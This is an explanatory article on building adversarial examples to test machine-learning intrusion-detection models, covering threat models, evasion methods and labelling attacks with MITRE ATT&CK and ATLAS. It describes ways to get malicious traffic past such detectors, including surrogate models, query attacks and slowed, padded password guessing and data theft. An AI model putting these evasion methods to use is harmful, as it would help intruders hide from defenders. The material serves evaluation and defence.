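# Adversarial Examples for Testing Intrusion-Detection Models: Matching Attacks to a Threat Taxonomy

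## Intrusion-detection models and adversarial examples

An intrusion-detection system is software that monitors a network or computer for signs of attack and alerts the people responsible for it. Many such systems now contain an intrusion-detection model, a machine-learning classifier that marks network traffic or host activity as benign or malicious. An attacker who suspects a model is in place has a reason to change the attack so that the model marks it as benign. Evaluators imitate this attacker by modifying recorded attacks, called base attacks, until the model misses them. Each modified attack is an adversarial example. Evaluators may also label the attacks using a catalogue of real threats such as MITRE ATT&CK.

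### What the systems monitor and how they detect

In *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, Scarfone and Mell (2007) sort intrusion-detection systems mainly by the events they monitor. Network-based systems examine traffic on part of a network, while host-based systems examine activity on a single computer, such as its processes, log entries and file changes. The guide is old but has not been replaced. Its publisher, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), released a draft revision in 2012 and later retired the draft.

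Ptacek and Newsham (1998) explain in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* that a network-based intrusion-detection system can detect low-level packet manipulation and connect attacks on several machines, but has to infer what those machines do with the packets they receive. A host-based system gets that information from the operating system but has little access to low-level network events.

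Signature-based detection, the older method, compares each packet or log entry with a list of signatures, which are patterns that correspond to known threats. In an example from Scarfone and Mell, a signature for malware e-mailed as freepics.exe fails if the attacker renames the file freepics2.exe. Anomaly detection builds a profile of normal activity over days or weeks and raises an alarm when current activity differs enough from it, for instance when Web traffic takes up much more of the bandwidth than usual. It can catch previously unseen attacks, but it also raises alarms about harmless new activity, such as a monthly maintenance job that did not run while the system was building the profile.

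Some intrusion-detection models learn from benign activity alone and are anomaly detectors. Others learn from labelled examples of benign and malicious activity. Like signature systems, these depend on previously collected attacks, but they draw a boundary between the two classes instead of keeping a list of exact patterns. A trivial variation on a known attack will often stay on the malicious side of that boundary, but a variation designed to cross it may be classified as benign.

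### From packets to a verdict

Many network models take numerical summaries of traffic as input instead of the packets themselves. Software first groups packets that share the same pair of addresses, pair of ports and protocol, and treats each group as one conversation. When the conversation ends, or after a period of inactivity, the software writes a flow, which is a summary record with entries such as duration, packet count and byte count. It then uses the flow to compute features, the numbers given to the model. For a 2-second conversation of 12 packets and 4,800 bytes, the features might include those three figures, the average packet size (400 bytes) and the packet rate (6 per second). Developers usually rescale the features so that byte counts in the millions do not outweigh durations of a few seconds.

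The model takes the resulting list of numbers, x, and computes a score s(x), say between 0 and 1. The verdict f(x) is "malicious" if s(x) is at least a threshold t, and "benign" otherwise.

A flow record of this kind omits the contents of the packets, so a harmless upload and a theft of data can look nearly the same. On a host, the raw data are log events or system calls (a program's requests for services from the operating system), and the software typically counts events or cuts the sequence into short windows. In both cases the model works on a reduced description, and an attacker can alter whatever the description omits without changing the model's classification.

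### Detection rate, false-positive rate and rare attacks

The detection rate is the share of malicious inputs that trigger an alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that do. Lowering the threshold t catches more attacks but also flags more benign traffic. Scarfone and Mell observe that many organisations accept more false positives to miss fewer attacks, which takes up more of their analysts' time.

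How much they pay depends on how rare attacks are. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, published in 2000, worked this out with Bayes' theorem. Write I for an intrusion and A for an alarm. The person who receives an alarm wants to know P(I|A), the probability that it is real:

P(I|A) = P(I)·P(A|I) / [P(I)·P(A|I) + P(not I)·P(A|not I)]

Here P(A|I) is the detection rate and P(A|not I) is the false-positive rate. Axelsson imagined a small installation that generates 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches ten records. P(I) is then 20 in 1,000,000, or 0.00002. If the detection rate is 1, about 66% of alarms are real at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, but only about 2% are real at a rate of 1 in 1,000.

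Counting events gives the same result. At ten records per event, there are 100,000 events a day, so a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 yields about 100 false alarms beside the two real ones. A rate of 1%, respectable in many other uses of machine learning, yields about 1,000. The detection rate matters much less. When Axelsson lowered it from 1 to 0.7 at his strictest false-positive rate, the share of alarms that were real fell from 66% to 58%. He had no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, but studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested to him that people would stop trusting a device well before half its alarms were false.

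These numbers matter for evasion in two ways. First, operators have to set the threshold high to keep false alarms tolerable, and an attacker only needs to bring an attack's score below it. Second, missed attacks barely change summary statistics. On Axelsson's assumptions, a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99.998% of records correctly.

### The definition of an adversarial example

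In its usual mathematical form, the search for an adversarial example begins with an input x that the model classifies correctly, here a base attack with f(x) = "malicious", and looks for the smallest change d that reverses the verdict:

minimise ‖d‖ subject to f(x + d) = "benign"

The bars stand for some measure of the size of d. This measure may be the number of features that change, the largest change in any single feature, or the straight-line distance between x and x + d.

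Researchers took this formula from work on images, where d is kept imperceptible so that the true label stays the same. If nobody can see a difference between the original picture and the altered one, both show the same thing, and a classifier that gives the altered picture a different label must be wrong.

Imperceptibility has no direct meaning for traffic, because nobody recognises an attack by looking at a list of flow features. The distance between two such lists also has no steady relation to the harm an attack does. Changing a destination port by one can direct the whole attack at a service that is not there. Spreading an intrusion over six hours instead of six minutes changes the duration feature greatly, but the extra time may be the only drawback for the attacker. The distance also depends on how the developers rescaled the features. A small d can roughly indicate how close the base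 attack was to the model's boundary, but it cannot guarantee that x + d describes an attack. The evaluator therefore needs to require separately that the modified attack still has its harmful effect.

### Two attacks in every test

A test with adversarial examples contains two attacks. The intrusion targets the network, to take over a machine, steal data or put a service out of action, while the evasion targets the model and succeeds when the model classifies the traffic as benign. Either can succeed without the other. An intrusion that works but sets off an alarm is an ordinary detection. A modification can also bring the model's score below the threshold but break the intrusion. The traffic is then harmless, or at least no longer the attack that the evaluator started from, so "benign" may be the correct answer, but an evaluator who checks only the classification will count it as a failure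 of the model.

Security practitioners defined evasion in terms of both appearance and effect long before most of the machine-learning work. Scarfone and Mell define it as modifying malicious activity so that "its appearance changes but its effect is the same". The formula above covers only the appearance.

Evasion also differs from poisoning, in which the attacker changes the model by corrupting its training data. In evasion the attacker changes only the input. Systems that keep learning while in use are especially exposed to poisoning, because an attacker can begin with small amounts of malicious activity and increase them so slowly that the profile of normal behaviour shifts to include them. Scarfone and Mell classify this technique as evasion, which is understandable from the defender's side, since the attack goes unnoticed. The distinction matters for testing because an evaluator who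 wants to measure evasion has to hold the model fixed throughout.

### Feature space and problem space

The d in the formula is a change to a list of numbers, but attackers do not send such lists. The feature space is the set of all lists the model could receive. The problem space contains the real objects, such as packets, processes and log events, from which software computes the lists.

Suppose the model would class the earlier flow, with 12 packets, 4,800 bytes and an average packet size of 400 bytes, as benign if the byte count were 9,600. In feature space, the evaluator can change that one number, but if the others stay the same, the record describes 12 packets that average 400 bytes and total 9,600, which is impossible. In problem space, someone has to send the extra 4,800 bytes, either in larger packets, which raises the average size, or in more packets, which raises the packet count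 and probably the duration. The receiving program also has to tolerate the extra data, or the intrusion fails. Features that change unintentionally in this way are called side-effect features, and they may push the score back up.

The software easily converts each conversation in real traffic into a list of features, but converting a list back into traffic is hard. Many different conversations can share the same list, some lists correspond to no conversation, and a list doesn't show which of the possible conversations would still carry out the attack.

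Crude changes to a flow's features can greatly reduce detection. *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain*, a review by Alatwi and Morisset (2021), describes an experiment by Apruzzese and colleagues on three kinds of classifier. The experimenters added random amounts to three features (bytes exchanged, duration and total packets) without searching for the smallest change. The classifiers detected between 93% and 97% of the malicious flows before the modification and between 31% and 34% afterwards. These percentages measure only evasion, not whether an attack with the new durations and byte counts would still have worked.

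### Evasion research before and after machine learning

Attackers and researchers were evading detection systems well before those systems contained learned models. Ptacek and Newsham studied commercial products that searched network traffic for signatures. They observed that a monitor has to predict how the receiving machine will treat each packet, and that the packet alone often doesn't provide enough information to do so, because operating systems differ in which packets they accept and how they reassemble fragments. This makes two kinds of attack possible. In an insertion attack, the monitor accepts a packet that the receiving machine rejects, so the monitor reconstructs a message with extra characters in it and the signature no longer matches. In an evasion attack, a term they used more narrowly than it is used today, the receiving machine accepts a packet that the monitor rejects, so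 the monitor misses part of the message. A monitor that accepts fewer packets is less vulnerable to insertion but more vulnerable to evasion. Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular commercial systems, and all four were vulnerable to both attacks.

These attacks deliver the harmful request to its target intact, so they preserve its effect by construction. Host-based anomaly detection raised a harder problem. In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto (2002) examined a detector called pH, which records every run of six consecutive system calls that a program makes in normal use and treats any unfamiliar run as suspicious. They asked whether an attack could imitate normal behaviour closely enough to avoid an alarm, and formalised the question. Let A be the set of system-call sequences that the detector accepts without an alarm, and M the set of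 sequences that achieve the attacker's goal. A mimicry attack exists if and only if A and M share at least one member. A feature-space search that stops at a benign verdict finds a member of A without checking whether it is also in M.

Wagner and Soto trained the detector pH on a file server over two days and took an existing attack that pH detected. They then had a program search for a disguised version, padded with system calls that do nothing. The program found none, because some steps of the attack never occurred in the server's normal behaviour. They removed those steps and gave the attack a different harmful outcome, which they thought would satisfy an attacker just as well. This time the search succeeded. They checked the new sequence against the learned database and found no mismatches, but did not build the attack or run it. The result is strong evidence that pH would miss the sequence.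 The researchers only inferred that the sequence would do its damage, based on what each call does, and it is debatable whether it still counts as the same attack.

Attacks on learned classifiers began with spam filtering. In 2004 researchers showed that spammers could defeat simple filters by adding innocuous words to their messages. In 2012 and 2013 Battista Biggio and others used gradient methods against support vector machines and neural networks, and from 2014 Christian Szegedy and others applied them to deep networks that classify images. The gradient of the score, ∇s(x), measures how much the score would rise or fall with a slight increase in each feature. To lower the score, the attacker repeatedly replaces x with x − η∇s(x), where η sets the length of each small step, until the score drops below the threshold. This search is more systematic than guessing, but the attacker must have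 access to the model's internals or be able to train a stand-in for it.

The methods then spread to network detection. Alatwi and Morisset searched the literature in September 2021 and included 61 studies in their review. In one of these, Abusnaina and colleagues applied several attacks from image research to a neural network that classified flows, and the attacks caused misclassification 99.84% of the time. They nevertheless judged such attacks unsuitable for network flows, because flow features, unlike image pixels, depend heavily on one another, and because real packets must be able to produce the altered flow.

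## Deciding which attacker the test simulates

An evaluator can modify base attacks knowing the model's full specification or nothing about it, and can either edit feature values or send different packets. Each combination simulates a different attacker. The test produces an evasion rate, the share of originally detected attacks that the model misses after modification, and this rate applies only to the attacker simulated. Evaluators therefore need to write down a threat model before they start, stating the attacker's goal, knowledge and access, and what the attacker can change.

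### Two frameworks for describing an attacker

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published as NIST AI 100-2 E2025, classifies attacks on predictive models by their stage and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Attacks occur during either training or deployment. The attacker's goal is to make the system unavailable, to cause wrong predictions (an integrity violation) or to extract private information. The attacker may control the training data, the model, its source code or the inputs it receives in use, and may also be able to submit queries and see the answers. Knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows the training data, architecture and settings, through grey-box to black-box, where the attacker knows little or nothing about the model but may be able to query it.

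An evasion test simulates an attack that takes place at the deployment stage, aims to violate integrity and requires control over inputs. These three properties rule out poisoning, model theft and attempts to overload the model, but they don't fully specify the attacker. The taxonomy's grey-box category covers both an attacker who can guess three features and one who knows everything except the training data. None of the four dimensions records whether the attacker changes packets or feature values, although Vassilev and colleagues discuss how hard it is to turn changes in feature space into real ones.

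In *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021) describe a more specific attacker, who already controls at least one device inside the monitored network and wants to keep that access without setting off alarms. They list five elements this attacker may have power over and judge how easily the attacker could gain that power.

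| Element | Possible forms | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Read access, write access or none | Requires a breach of a well-protected machine or of the vendor |
| Feature set | No, partial or full knowledge | Partial knowledge is likely, because experts can guess common features |
| Detection model | No, partial or full knowledge | Unlikely |
| Oracle (feedback on verdicts) | Absent, limited or unlimited | Usually limited at best |
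| Manipulation depth | Problem space or feature space | Feature space requires control of the software that computes the features |

The most realistic attacker in this framework changes real traffic, knows some of the features, has no access to the training data and receives no feedback. The least realistic category includes attacks that work only in feature space and attacks that need the internals of a commercial product. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that anyone with that much control over the detector has more direct ways to get around it.

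A white-box test on feature values therefore counts as evasion under the NIST taxonomy but is unrealistic by the standards of Apruzzese and colleagues. The two frameworks are compatible because the NIST taxonomy sorts attacks by kind, while Apruzzese and colleagues rank them by how hard they would be to carry out. An evaluator can use the NIST dimensions to identify the kind of attack the test covers and the five elements to specify the details.

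### Why queries are the hardest assumption

In a query attack, the attacker submits an input, observes the model's answer and uses it to choose the next input. Score-based methods need the model's numerical score, while decision-based methods need only the verdict. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. Query access is a natural assumption for a cloud service that sells predictions, because customers receive an answer for everything they send. An intrusion-detection system sends its alerts to a console for security staff, so attackers can submit inputs by generating traffic but do not see the verdicts.

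Sending the inputs also risks detection. Apruzzese and colleagues note that organisations use several layers of detection, that each query adds anomalous traffic, and that many queries in a short time can trigger even simple statistical alarms. A careful attacker would spread the queries over days or weeks. At one query every ten minutes, 1,000 queries would take about a week, and any one of them could lead the defender to the machine that sent it.

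They identify three situations in which an attacker could see the verdicts:

- The detector is connected to a system that blocks malicious traffic automatically. The attacker can then see which connections fail, but has to know that the detector caused the failure.
- The attacker has access to the detector's logs or console, which is unlikely because only administrators can normally open them.
- The organisation uses a commercial detector and the attacker buys the same one. This allows unlimited queries in a private laboratory, but the attacker has to find out which product to buy, pay for it and imitate the organisation's network and settings.

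On the second situation, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) raise a further objection in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, a draft dated March 2026. They argue that an attacker with enough control to collect the detector's verdicts could find a successful modification by trial and error, with little need for sophisticated optimisation, and conclude that this is no longer a machine-learning problem. It may still be a problem for the defender, because an attack found by trial and error evades the model just as well. A threat model that includes queries should state how the attacker sees the answers and how many queries the attacker can make.

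### Attacks without queries

An attacker who cannot see verdicts can train a surrogate model, a stand-in for the target. The attacker builds adversarial examples against the surrogate, whose internals are fully known, and sends them to the target, hoping to fool it too. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to learn overlapping decision boundaries. The defender sees less of this attack than of one that relies on queries, because most of the work happens on the attacker's own machines. The main difficulty is getting the data to train a surrogate that resembles the target. The attacker needs similar traffic, labels for it and a good idea of the target's features.

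Some published tests probably give the attacker better data than a real attacker would have. *Penetrating the Power Grid*, by Mutua, Nadjm-Tehrani and Matoušek, uses the five elements from Apruzzese and colleagues to describe an insider who has administrative access to an electricity network and knows the detector's features but not its algorithm. The researchers split a dataset from one laboratory testbed into two equivalent parts, one for the defender and one for the attacker, reasoning that the insider could get the data by recording network traffic. One of their two attack methods lowered the accuracy of the best classifier from 94.6% to 70.9%. But recorded traffic comes without labels, and it would probably match the defender's training data less closely than one half of a laboratory dataset matches the other. elShehaby and Matrawy raise a similar objection to a botnet study by Debicha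 and colleagues, in which the attacker has half of the target's training data.

Side channels are indirect signs of the detector's behavior. elShehaby and Matrawy describe an attack by Ennaji and colleagues that uses response times, processor load and lost packets to infer how the detector reacts. These signs also depend on other traffic and on the hardware, so they are less reliable than the detector's verdicts. Collecting them requires long access to the network, which puts the attacker at risk of being detected, much as querying does.

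Blind changes, such as padding packets with random bytes, require no knowledge of the model and no feedback. elShehaby and Matrawy consider them the most practical option. They are also the least predictable, because a blind change can make an attack easier to detect and the attacker has no way of knowing whether it did.

### How well attacks transfer between models

Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, tested how well adversarial examples transfer across fifteen models. The data were 6.3 million flow records, about 82% of them benign, from NF-UQ-NIDS, which combines several intrusion datasets in one format. Alatawi generated 205,224 adversarial examples by applying eight attack methods to a surrogate model, a neural network. Because the surrogate was also one of the fifteen models tested, the averages for all fifteen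 include one white-box result.

The models detected an average of 87% of attacks in unmodified test data, and 67% in a test set that contained both the original attacks and the adversarial examples. The detection rate fell from 97% to 65% for a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, but only from 98% to 87% for LightGBM, another method based on decision trees. It fell from 91% to 80% for a second neural network, much less than for the random forest, so similarity to the surrogate was a poor predictor of vulnerability.

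Success rates also depended heavily on the attack method. PGD, FGSM and DeepFool had median success rates between 82% and 88% across the models, while JSMA and one version of the Carlini-Wagner attack had the lowest medians. An evaluator who tried only one of these last two would have gotten a much more reassuring result.

Alatawi gives the average success rate against undefended models as 41% in the abstract and conclusion, but as 56% in the discussion of defences. The detection rates support the higher figure. The test set contained 230,879 original attacks and 205,224 adversarial examples. If the models detected 87% of the originals and 67% of the whole set, they missed about 55% of the adversarial examples. Some of these came from attacks that the models had missed before modification, so 55% is not an evasion rate in the sense used above.

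Alatawi calls the setting black-box transfer because the other fourteen models played no part in building the examples. The simulated attacker still has a lot of power over the five elements, since it knows the exact features, trains the surrogate on the targets' training data and edits feature values directly. The results show that models trained on the same data share many weaknesses, but not how often an intruder with different data would succeed.

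Alatawi also trained a group of LightGBM models on adversarial examples, which reduced the average attack success rate to 3%. The training and test examples came from the same surrogate and eight methods, so the result doesn't cover an attacker who uses another method or adapts to the defence. Vassilev and colleagues recommend testing defences against attackers who adapt.

### The attack tree

An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal and repeatedly breaks it down into what the attacker would need. Some of these requirements are alternatives, while others must be met together. elShehaby and Matrawy built a tree for evasion from a review of research published since 2022 and marked the requirements they considered doubtful.

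The tree first divides into adversarial features and adversarial packets. To use adversarial features, the attacker must access the list of numbers inside the detector, find out which features can change, and have current knowledge of the model. An outsider normally cannot access the list, which alone makes this route impractical.

Adversarial packets are easier to produce than adversarial feature values because attackers can change their own traffic. The modified packets must still work on the network and do harm, and the attacker must account for features that change as a side effect. The attacker must also work out which packets will produce the desired feature values. Choosing those values requires knowledge of the features and the model, so attackers who modify packets still face most of the difficulties of modifying features directly.

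elShehaby and Matrawy found some feasibility in three of the tree's lowest entries: blind changes, side channels, and up-to-date knowledge of the training data, which the attacker could use to build a surrogate. Because all three have the weaknesses described above, they conclude that evasion remains impractical. Their position is more moderate than the title of the paper suggests. They accept that these attacks could do serious damage, and object mainly that researchers assume too much about what attackers know and can access.

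The tree contains no probabilities or costs, so the conclusion depends on their judgement of each requirement. At least one seems too favourable to the defender. They doubt that attackers can keep a modified attack harmful, partly because published studies have not evaluated this thoroughly. A researcher who edits a recorded flow cannot see whether the attack would still work, but a real attacker often can, for example by checking whether a stolen file has arrived. An attacker who makes blind changes can also skip many of the tree's requirements, because they are not trying to produce particular feature values.

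### The retraining experiment

elShehaby and Matrawy also argue that an attacker's knowledge of a model goes out of date when the defender retrains it. They tested this on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset of network traffic divided by day. They built three detectors: a fully connected neural network, a convolutional neural network and a linear support vector machine. Over three consecutive days they retrained each one daily on a random sample of old and new data.

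The simulated attacker had full knowledge of the model on day n. The researchers used three gradient methods: FGSM, which makes one step in feature space, and BIM and PGD, which make several smaller ones. They then used the gradients from day n to attack the models on days n, n+1 and n+2. These are the results for PGD:

| Detector | Measure | Before attack | Day n | Day n+1 | Day n+2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
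| Fully connected network | Accuracy | 99.7% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| | Detection rate | 100% | 50.1% | 89.6% | 86.1% |
| Convolutional network | Accuracy | 99.7% | 58.4% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| | Detection rate | 100% | 92.0% | 96.9% | 98.2% |
| Support vector machine | Accuracy | 99.8% | 15.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| | Detection rate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

With all three methods, accuracy and the F1 score were both above 90% again on days n+1 and n+2. The F1 score combines the detection rate with precision, the share of alarms that are real.

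Detection rates measure evasion better than accuracy does. The researchers modified the entire test set, including the benign records, so accuracy also fell when the detectors raised false alarms about benign traffic. These false alarms account for most of the convolutional network's loss of accuracy on day n, when it still detected 92% of attacks. The fully connected network recovered less than its accuracy suggests. Two days after the attacker's information was current, it still missed about one attack in seven.

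elShehaby and Matrawy explain the recovery by the way gradient methods work. The changes closely follow the model's weights, so they no longer point in the right direction once retraining has shifted those weights. They suggest that carefully designed changes may then be little better than random noise, which a comparison with random changes of the same size could test. They also acknowledge that an update can make a model vulnerable to inputs it previously classified correctly.

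The experiment covers only three days and tests only feature-space changes on one dataset, which has known errors in its features and labels. Retraining would do little against blind changes, which do not depend on gradients, or against an attacker who obtains the new model each day. Retraining may also expose the model to poisoning, although Apruzzese and colleagues consider this attack unreliable because attackers cannot tell whether the defender will train on their traffic.

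### The worst case and what each attacker can show

The usual defense of unrealistic attackers is that a test should cover the worst case, and Vassilev and colleagues give this as the main reason for studying white-box attacks. elShehaby and Matrawy's experiment tests the worst case only on day n, when the support vector machine detected none of the modified attacks. On days n+1 and n+2, the attacker had an outdated model and was no longer the strongest possible, although they justify the experiment by arguing that if simple retraining helps against the strongest attacker, it should also help against weaker ones.

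A worst-case test can provide an upper bound on a real attacker's evasion rate. For a base attack x, let S(x) be the set of modified versions an attacker can produce. Evasion is possible if the model classifies at least one of them as benign. If S_real(x) ⊆ S_test(x) for every base attack, the real attacker cannot evade the model more often than the best possible attacker in the test.

The condition is easy to violate. Feature-space methods usually keep changes small, so the test leaves out large changes that a real attacker could make, such as a much longer duration. The search can also miss successful modifications within the set it covers. Vassilev and colleagues describe many defences that did well in their original tests but later failed against stronger attacks, including 13 that Tramèr and colleagues defeated in one study.

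These limits determine what a test can support:

| Simulated attacker | If many attacks evade the model | If few do |
|---|---|---|
| White-box, feature values | The model is sensitive to these changes, but real traffic might not be able to produce them | Good evidence of resistance to weaker attackers limited to the same changes, provided the search was strong |
| White-box, real traffic | Someone who obtained the model could evade it | The same, for the traffic changes tested |
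| Grey-box, with a surrogate | An attacker with the stated data and feature knowledge could evade it | An attacker with better data might still succeed |
| Black-box, with queries or side channels | Evasion is possible where the attacker can get this feedback | More attempts or clearer feedback might change the result |
| Black-box, blind changes | Attackers could evade it without studying the model | Little evidence of safety against anyone better informed |

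### An example threat model

Suppose an attacker controls an employee's account on one office computer and wants to send 2 gigabytes of documents to a rented server on the internet. The organisation has built its own detector, which classifies flows at the edge of the office network and alerts security staff but does not block traffic automatically.

| Part of the threat model | Choice for this test |
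|---|---|
| Goal of the intrusion | Deliver all the documents intact within 48 hours |
| Goal of the evasion | Have the model classify every flow in the transfer as benign |
| Stage | Deployment, with the model fixed throughout the test |
| Access | One user account and the outside server, but not the detector or its console |
| Knowledge of features | Partial: the attacker guesses that the model uses duration, packet counts and byte counts |
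| Knowledge of the model | None |
| Training data | No access, but the attacker can record this computer's traffic and download public datasets |
| Feedback | None from the detector; the attacker sees only whether the documents arrive |
| Can change | Packet sizes and timing, the number of connections, and the server's replies |
| Cannot change | The documents to deliver, other computers' traffic, and the flow records themselves |

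The 48-hour limit requires an average speed of about 12 kilobytes per second. The evaluator should reject any modification that slows the transfer below that, even if the model classifies the modified traffic as benign. The attacker controls both ends of the connection and can therefore change the server's replies. elShehaby and Matrawy count return-traffic features among those an attacker cannot control. This is reasonable when the destination belongs to the victim, but it does not apply here.

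This threat model allows blind changes and a surrogate trained on the attacker's own recordings and public data. It excludes queries, because the documents arrive whether or not the detector raises an alarm. If the organisation began blocking suspicious connections automatically, the attacker could learn from the failed connections. The evaluator would then have to change the feedback entry to "limited" and set a maximum number of attempts. A white-box test with the same traffic changes could give an upper bound on the evasion rate, but it would need its own threat model, and its evasion rate would have to be reported separately.

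## Labelling test attacks with a threat taxonomy and measuring coverage

A threat model describes the attacker but does not specify which attacks the test includes. If an evaluator reports only that a model missed 30% of malicious flows, readers cannot tell whether it missed password guessing, data theft or floods of junk traffic. Labelling each base attack with an entry from a public catalogue lets evaluators report which kinds of attack the model missed and count how many known threats the test covers, although that count is easy to misread.

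### What the five catalogues list

MITRE (2026), the US non-profit that maintains ATT&CK, describes it as a knowledge base of adversary tactics and techniques based on real-world observations. A tactic is the attacker's goal, such as obtaining credentials. A technique is a method of reaching that goal, such as trying many passwords, and a procedure is a specific way of carrying out the technique. Many techniques have sub-techniques, which are narrower versions of the method. One technique can serve several tactics and one procedure can involve several techniques, so the levels do not form a strict hierarchy.

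CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) has listed individual vulnerabilities in particular products since 1999. CVE-2021-4034, for example, is a flaw in the Linux utility pkexec that lets an ordinary user gain administrator rights. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) lists the types of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities, such as failing to limit login attempts. CAPEC (Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification) lists general methods of exploiting such weaknesses. It overlaps with ATT&CK, but ATT&CK is organized around what intruders do once they have chosen a target.

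MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) lists attacks on AI systems. Release 2026.07 has 16 tactics, 14 of which correspond to ATT&CK tactics. The other two are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as training a surrogate or crafting adversarial data. MITRE grades each ATLAS technique as feasible, demonstrated or realised, so ATLAS can include attacks that nobody has yet seen in a real incident.

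An attack that guesses passwords on a remote-login service would have these entries:

| Catalogue | What it lists | Entry for password guessing |
|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK | Observed attacker behaviour | Brute Force: Password Guessing (T1110.001) |
| CVE | Vulnerabilities in particular products | None, unless the attack relies on a flaw in one product |
| CWE | Types of weakness | Improper Restriction of Excessive Authentication Attempts (CWE-307) |
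| CAPEC | Attack patterns | Password Brute Forcing (CAPEC-49) |
| ATLAS | Attacks on AI systems | None for the guessing itself |

A test built only from CVE entries would leave out password guessing and most other attacks that misuse software working as intended. ATT&CK includes these attacks, but one technique can cover the exploitation of hundreds of vulnerabilities. Evaluators can therefore label every base attack with an ATT&CK technique and add a CVE number where the attack depends on a particular flaw. CWE and CAPEC are less useful for labelling traffic because the weakness lies in the target system and may not be visible in the network data.

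### Why each example needs two labels

In an evasion test, an ATT&CK label identifies the intrusion, such as password guessing, so the base attack and its modified version have the same label. An ATLAS label identifies the evasion, but an attacker could use the same evasion to hide almost any intrusion.

Suppose a model detects 100 password-guessing attacks and 100 denial-of-service attacks. After an evaluator modifies the attacks, the model misses 80 of the denial-of-service attacks but still detects all the password-guessing attacks. With only ATLAS labels, the evaluator could report an evasion rate of 40%, which is wrong for both kinds of attack. With ATT&CK labels as well, the evaluator could report 80% for denial of service and 0% for password guessing.

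Two ATLAS techniques apply to most evasion tests. Craft Adversarial Data (AML.T0043) covers making the modified input, and Evade AI Model (AML.T0015) covers using it to get past the model. An evaluator who builds examples against a surrogate but never runs them on the target has tested only AML.T0043.

Other ATLAS entries can record parts of the threat model. Training a surrogate falls under Create Proxy AI Model (AML.T0005), and collecting public data for it falls under Acquire Public AI Artifacts: Datasets (AML.T0002.000). AI Model Inference API Access (AML.T0040) suits a cloud service that answers queries, but not a detector whose verdicts the attacker never sees.

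ATT&CK also has entries for avoiding detection, so it can be unclear whether a test attack needs an ATLAS label. For example, attackers were slowing down their password guessing to avoid account lockouts and simple alarms long before detectors used machine learning. The slow pace needs an ATLAS label if the evaluator added it to change the model's output, but not if the evaluator copied it from a known attacker, because it is then part of the base attack. The traffic could be identical in both cases, so the evaluator has to record the purpose of the change and keep the unmodified version.

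Evaluators should give the ATLAS label AML.T0015 to failed evasions too. If they labelled only the examples that the model missed, the evasion rate among labelled examples would be 100% by definition. The label should record what the simulated attacker tried to do, and a separate field should record the model's verdict.

### A password-guessing attack with both labels

Suppose an attacker who controls an office computer wants the password to an administrator's account on a server. The base attack tries 600 common passwords, one per second. The model detects the resulting run of short, similar connections.

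The evaluator first labels the goal as Credential Access (TA0006). The method is Brute Force (T1110), and the sub-technique is Password Guessing because the attacker tries likely passwords against a live service. A written description of the procedure includes the account, password list and pace, which have no ATT&CK identifiers.

The evaluator then trains a surrogate on recorded traffic and uses it to choose new timing and packet sizes. The modified attack makes one attempt every two minutes and pads some of its packets. The full record looks like this:

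| Field | Base attack | Modified attack |
|---|---|---|
| Tactic | Credential Access (TA0006) | Same |
| Technique | Brute Force: Password Guessing (T1110.001) | Same, provided the modified attack still guesses passwords |
| Procedure | 600 common passwords on one account, one per second | Same passwords and account, one every two minutes, with padding |
| Preparing the evasion | None | Create Proxy AI Model (AML.T0005); Craft Adversarial Data (AML.T0043) |
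| Evasion | None | Evade AI Model (AML.T0015) |
| Vulnerability | None | None |
| Catalogue versions | ATT&CK v20 | ATT&CK v20; ATLAS 2026.07 |

The modified attack takes 20 hours, and this slower pace may be why the model misses it. Only the procedure field records the duration, so no one could repeat the test if that field were dropped.

Other modifications would change the intrusion label. If the attacker tried one common password on each of 600 accounts, the number of attempts would stay the same, but the attack would count as Password Spraying (T1110.003) in ATT&CK. The evaluator therefore has to recheck the label after each modification.

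### Version drift

ATT&CK's catalogue changes, so a label that is correct when an evaluator assigns it can be misleading two years later. MITRE's *Version History* shows a new major version about every six months since October 2023. Minor versions mostly correct typos and data errors.

Version 19 of MITRE ATT&CK, released on April 28, 2026, split the enterprise tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). The old tactic had covered both hiding from security software and disabling it. Hermes Codex's *Decoding the MITRE ATT&CK v19 Update* (2026), an independent analysis, illustrates these two behaviors with an attacker who hides malicious code behind a trusted program and one who deletes the security software's sensor. Stealth kept the old identifier, TA0005, while Defense Impairment received a new one, TA0112, according to the security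 vendor D3 Security.

Because the identifier is reused, software may not catch outdated labels. Suppose an evaluator labelled an attack that switches off logging as TA0005 in 2025. A program that looks up the number in version 19 finds a valid entry, Stealth, and reports no error, although the attack now belongs under Defense Impairment. A search for the old name, Defense Evasion, would at least fail visibly. To correct the record, the evaluator has to check the technique or procedure, because attacks from both new tactics carry the same old number.

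The split also created a mismatch between ATLAS and ATT&CK. Release 2026.07 of ATLAS still has a tactic called Defense Evasion (AML.TA0007), which references TA0005 in ATT&CK. MITRE defines the ATLAS tactic as avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software, so the new meaning of TA0005 happens to fit it well. But readers who follow the reference will find a tactic with a different name and a narrower scope than the one ATLAS originally referenced.

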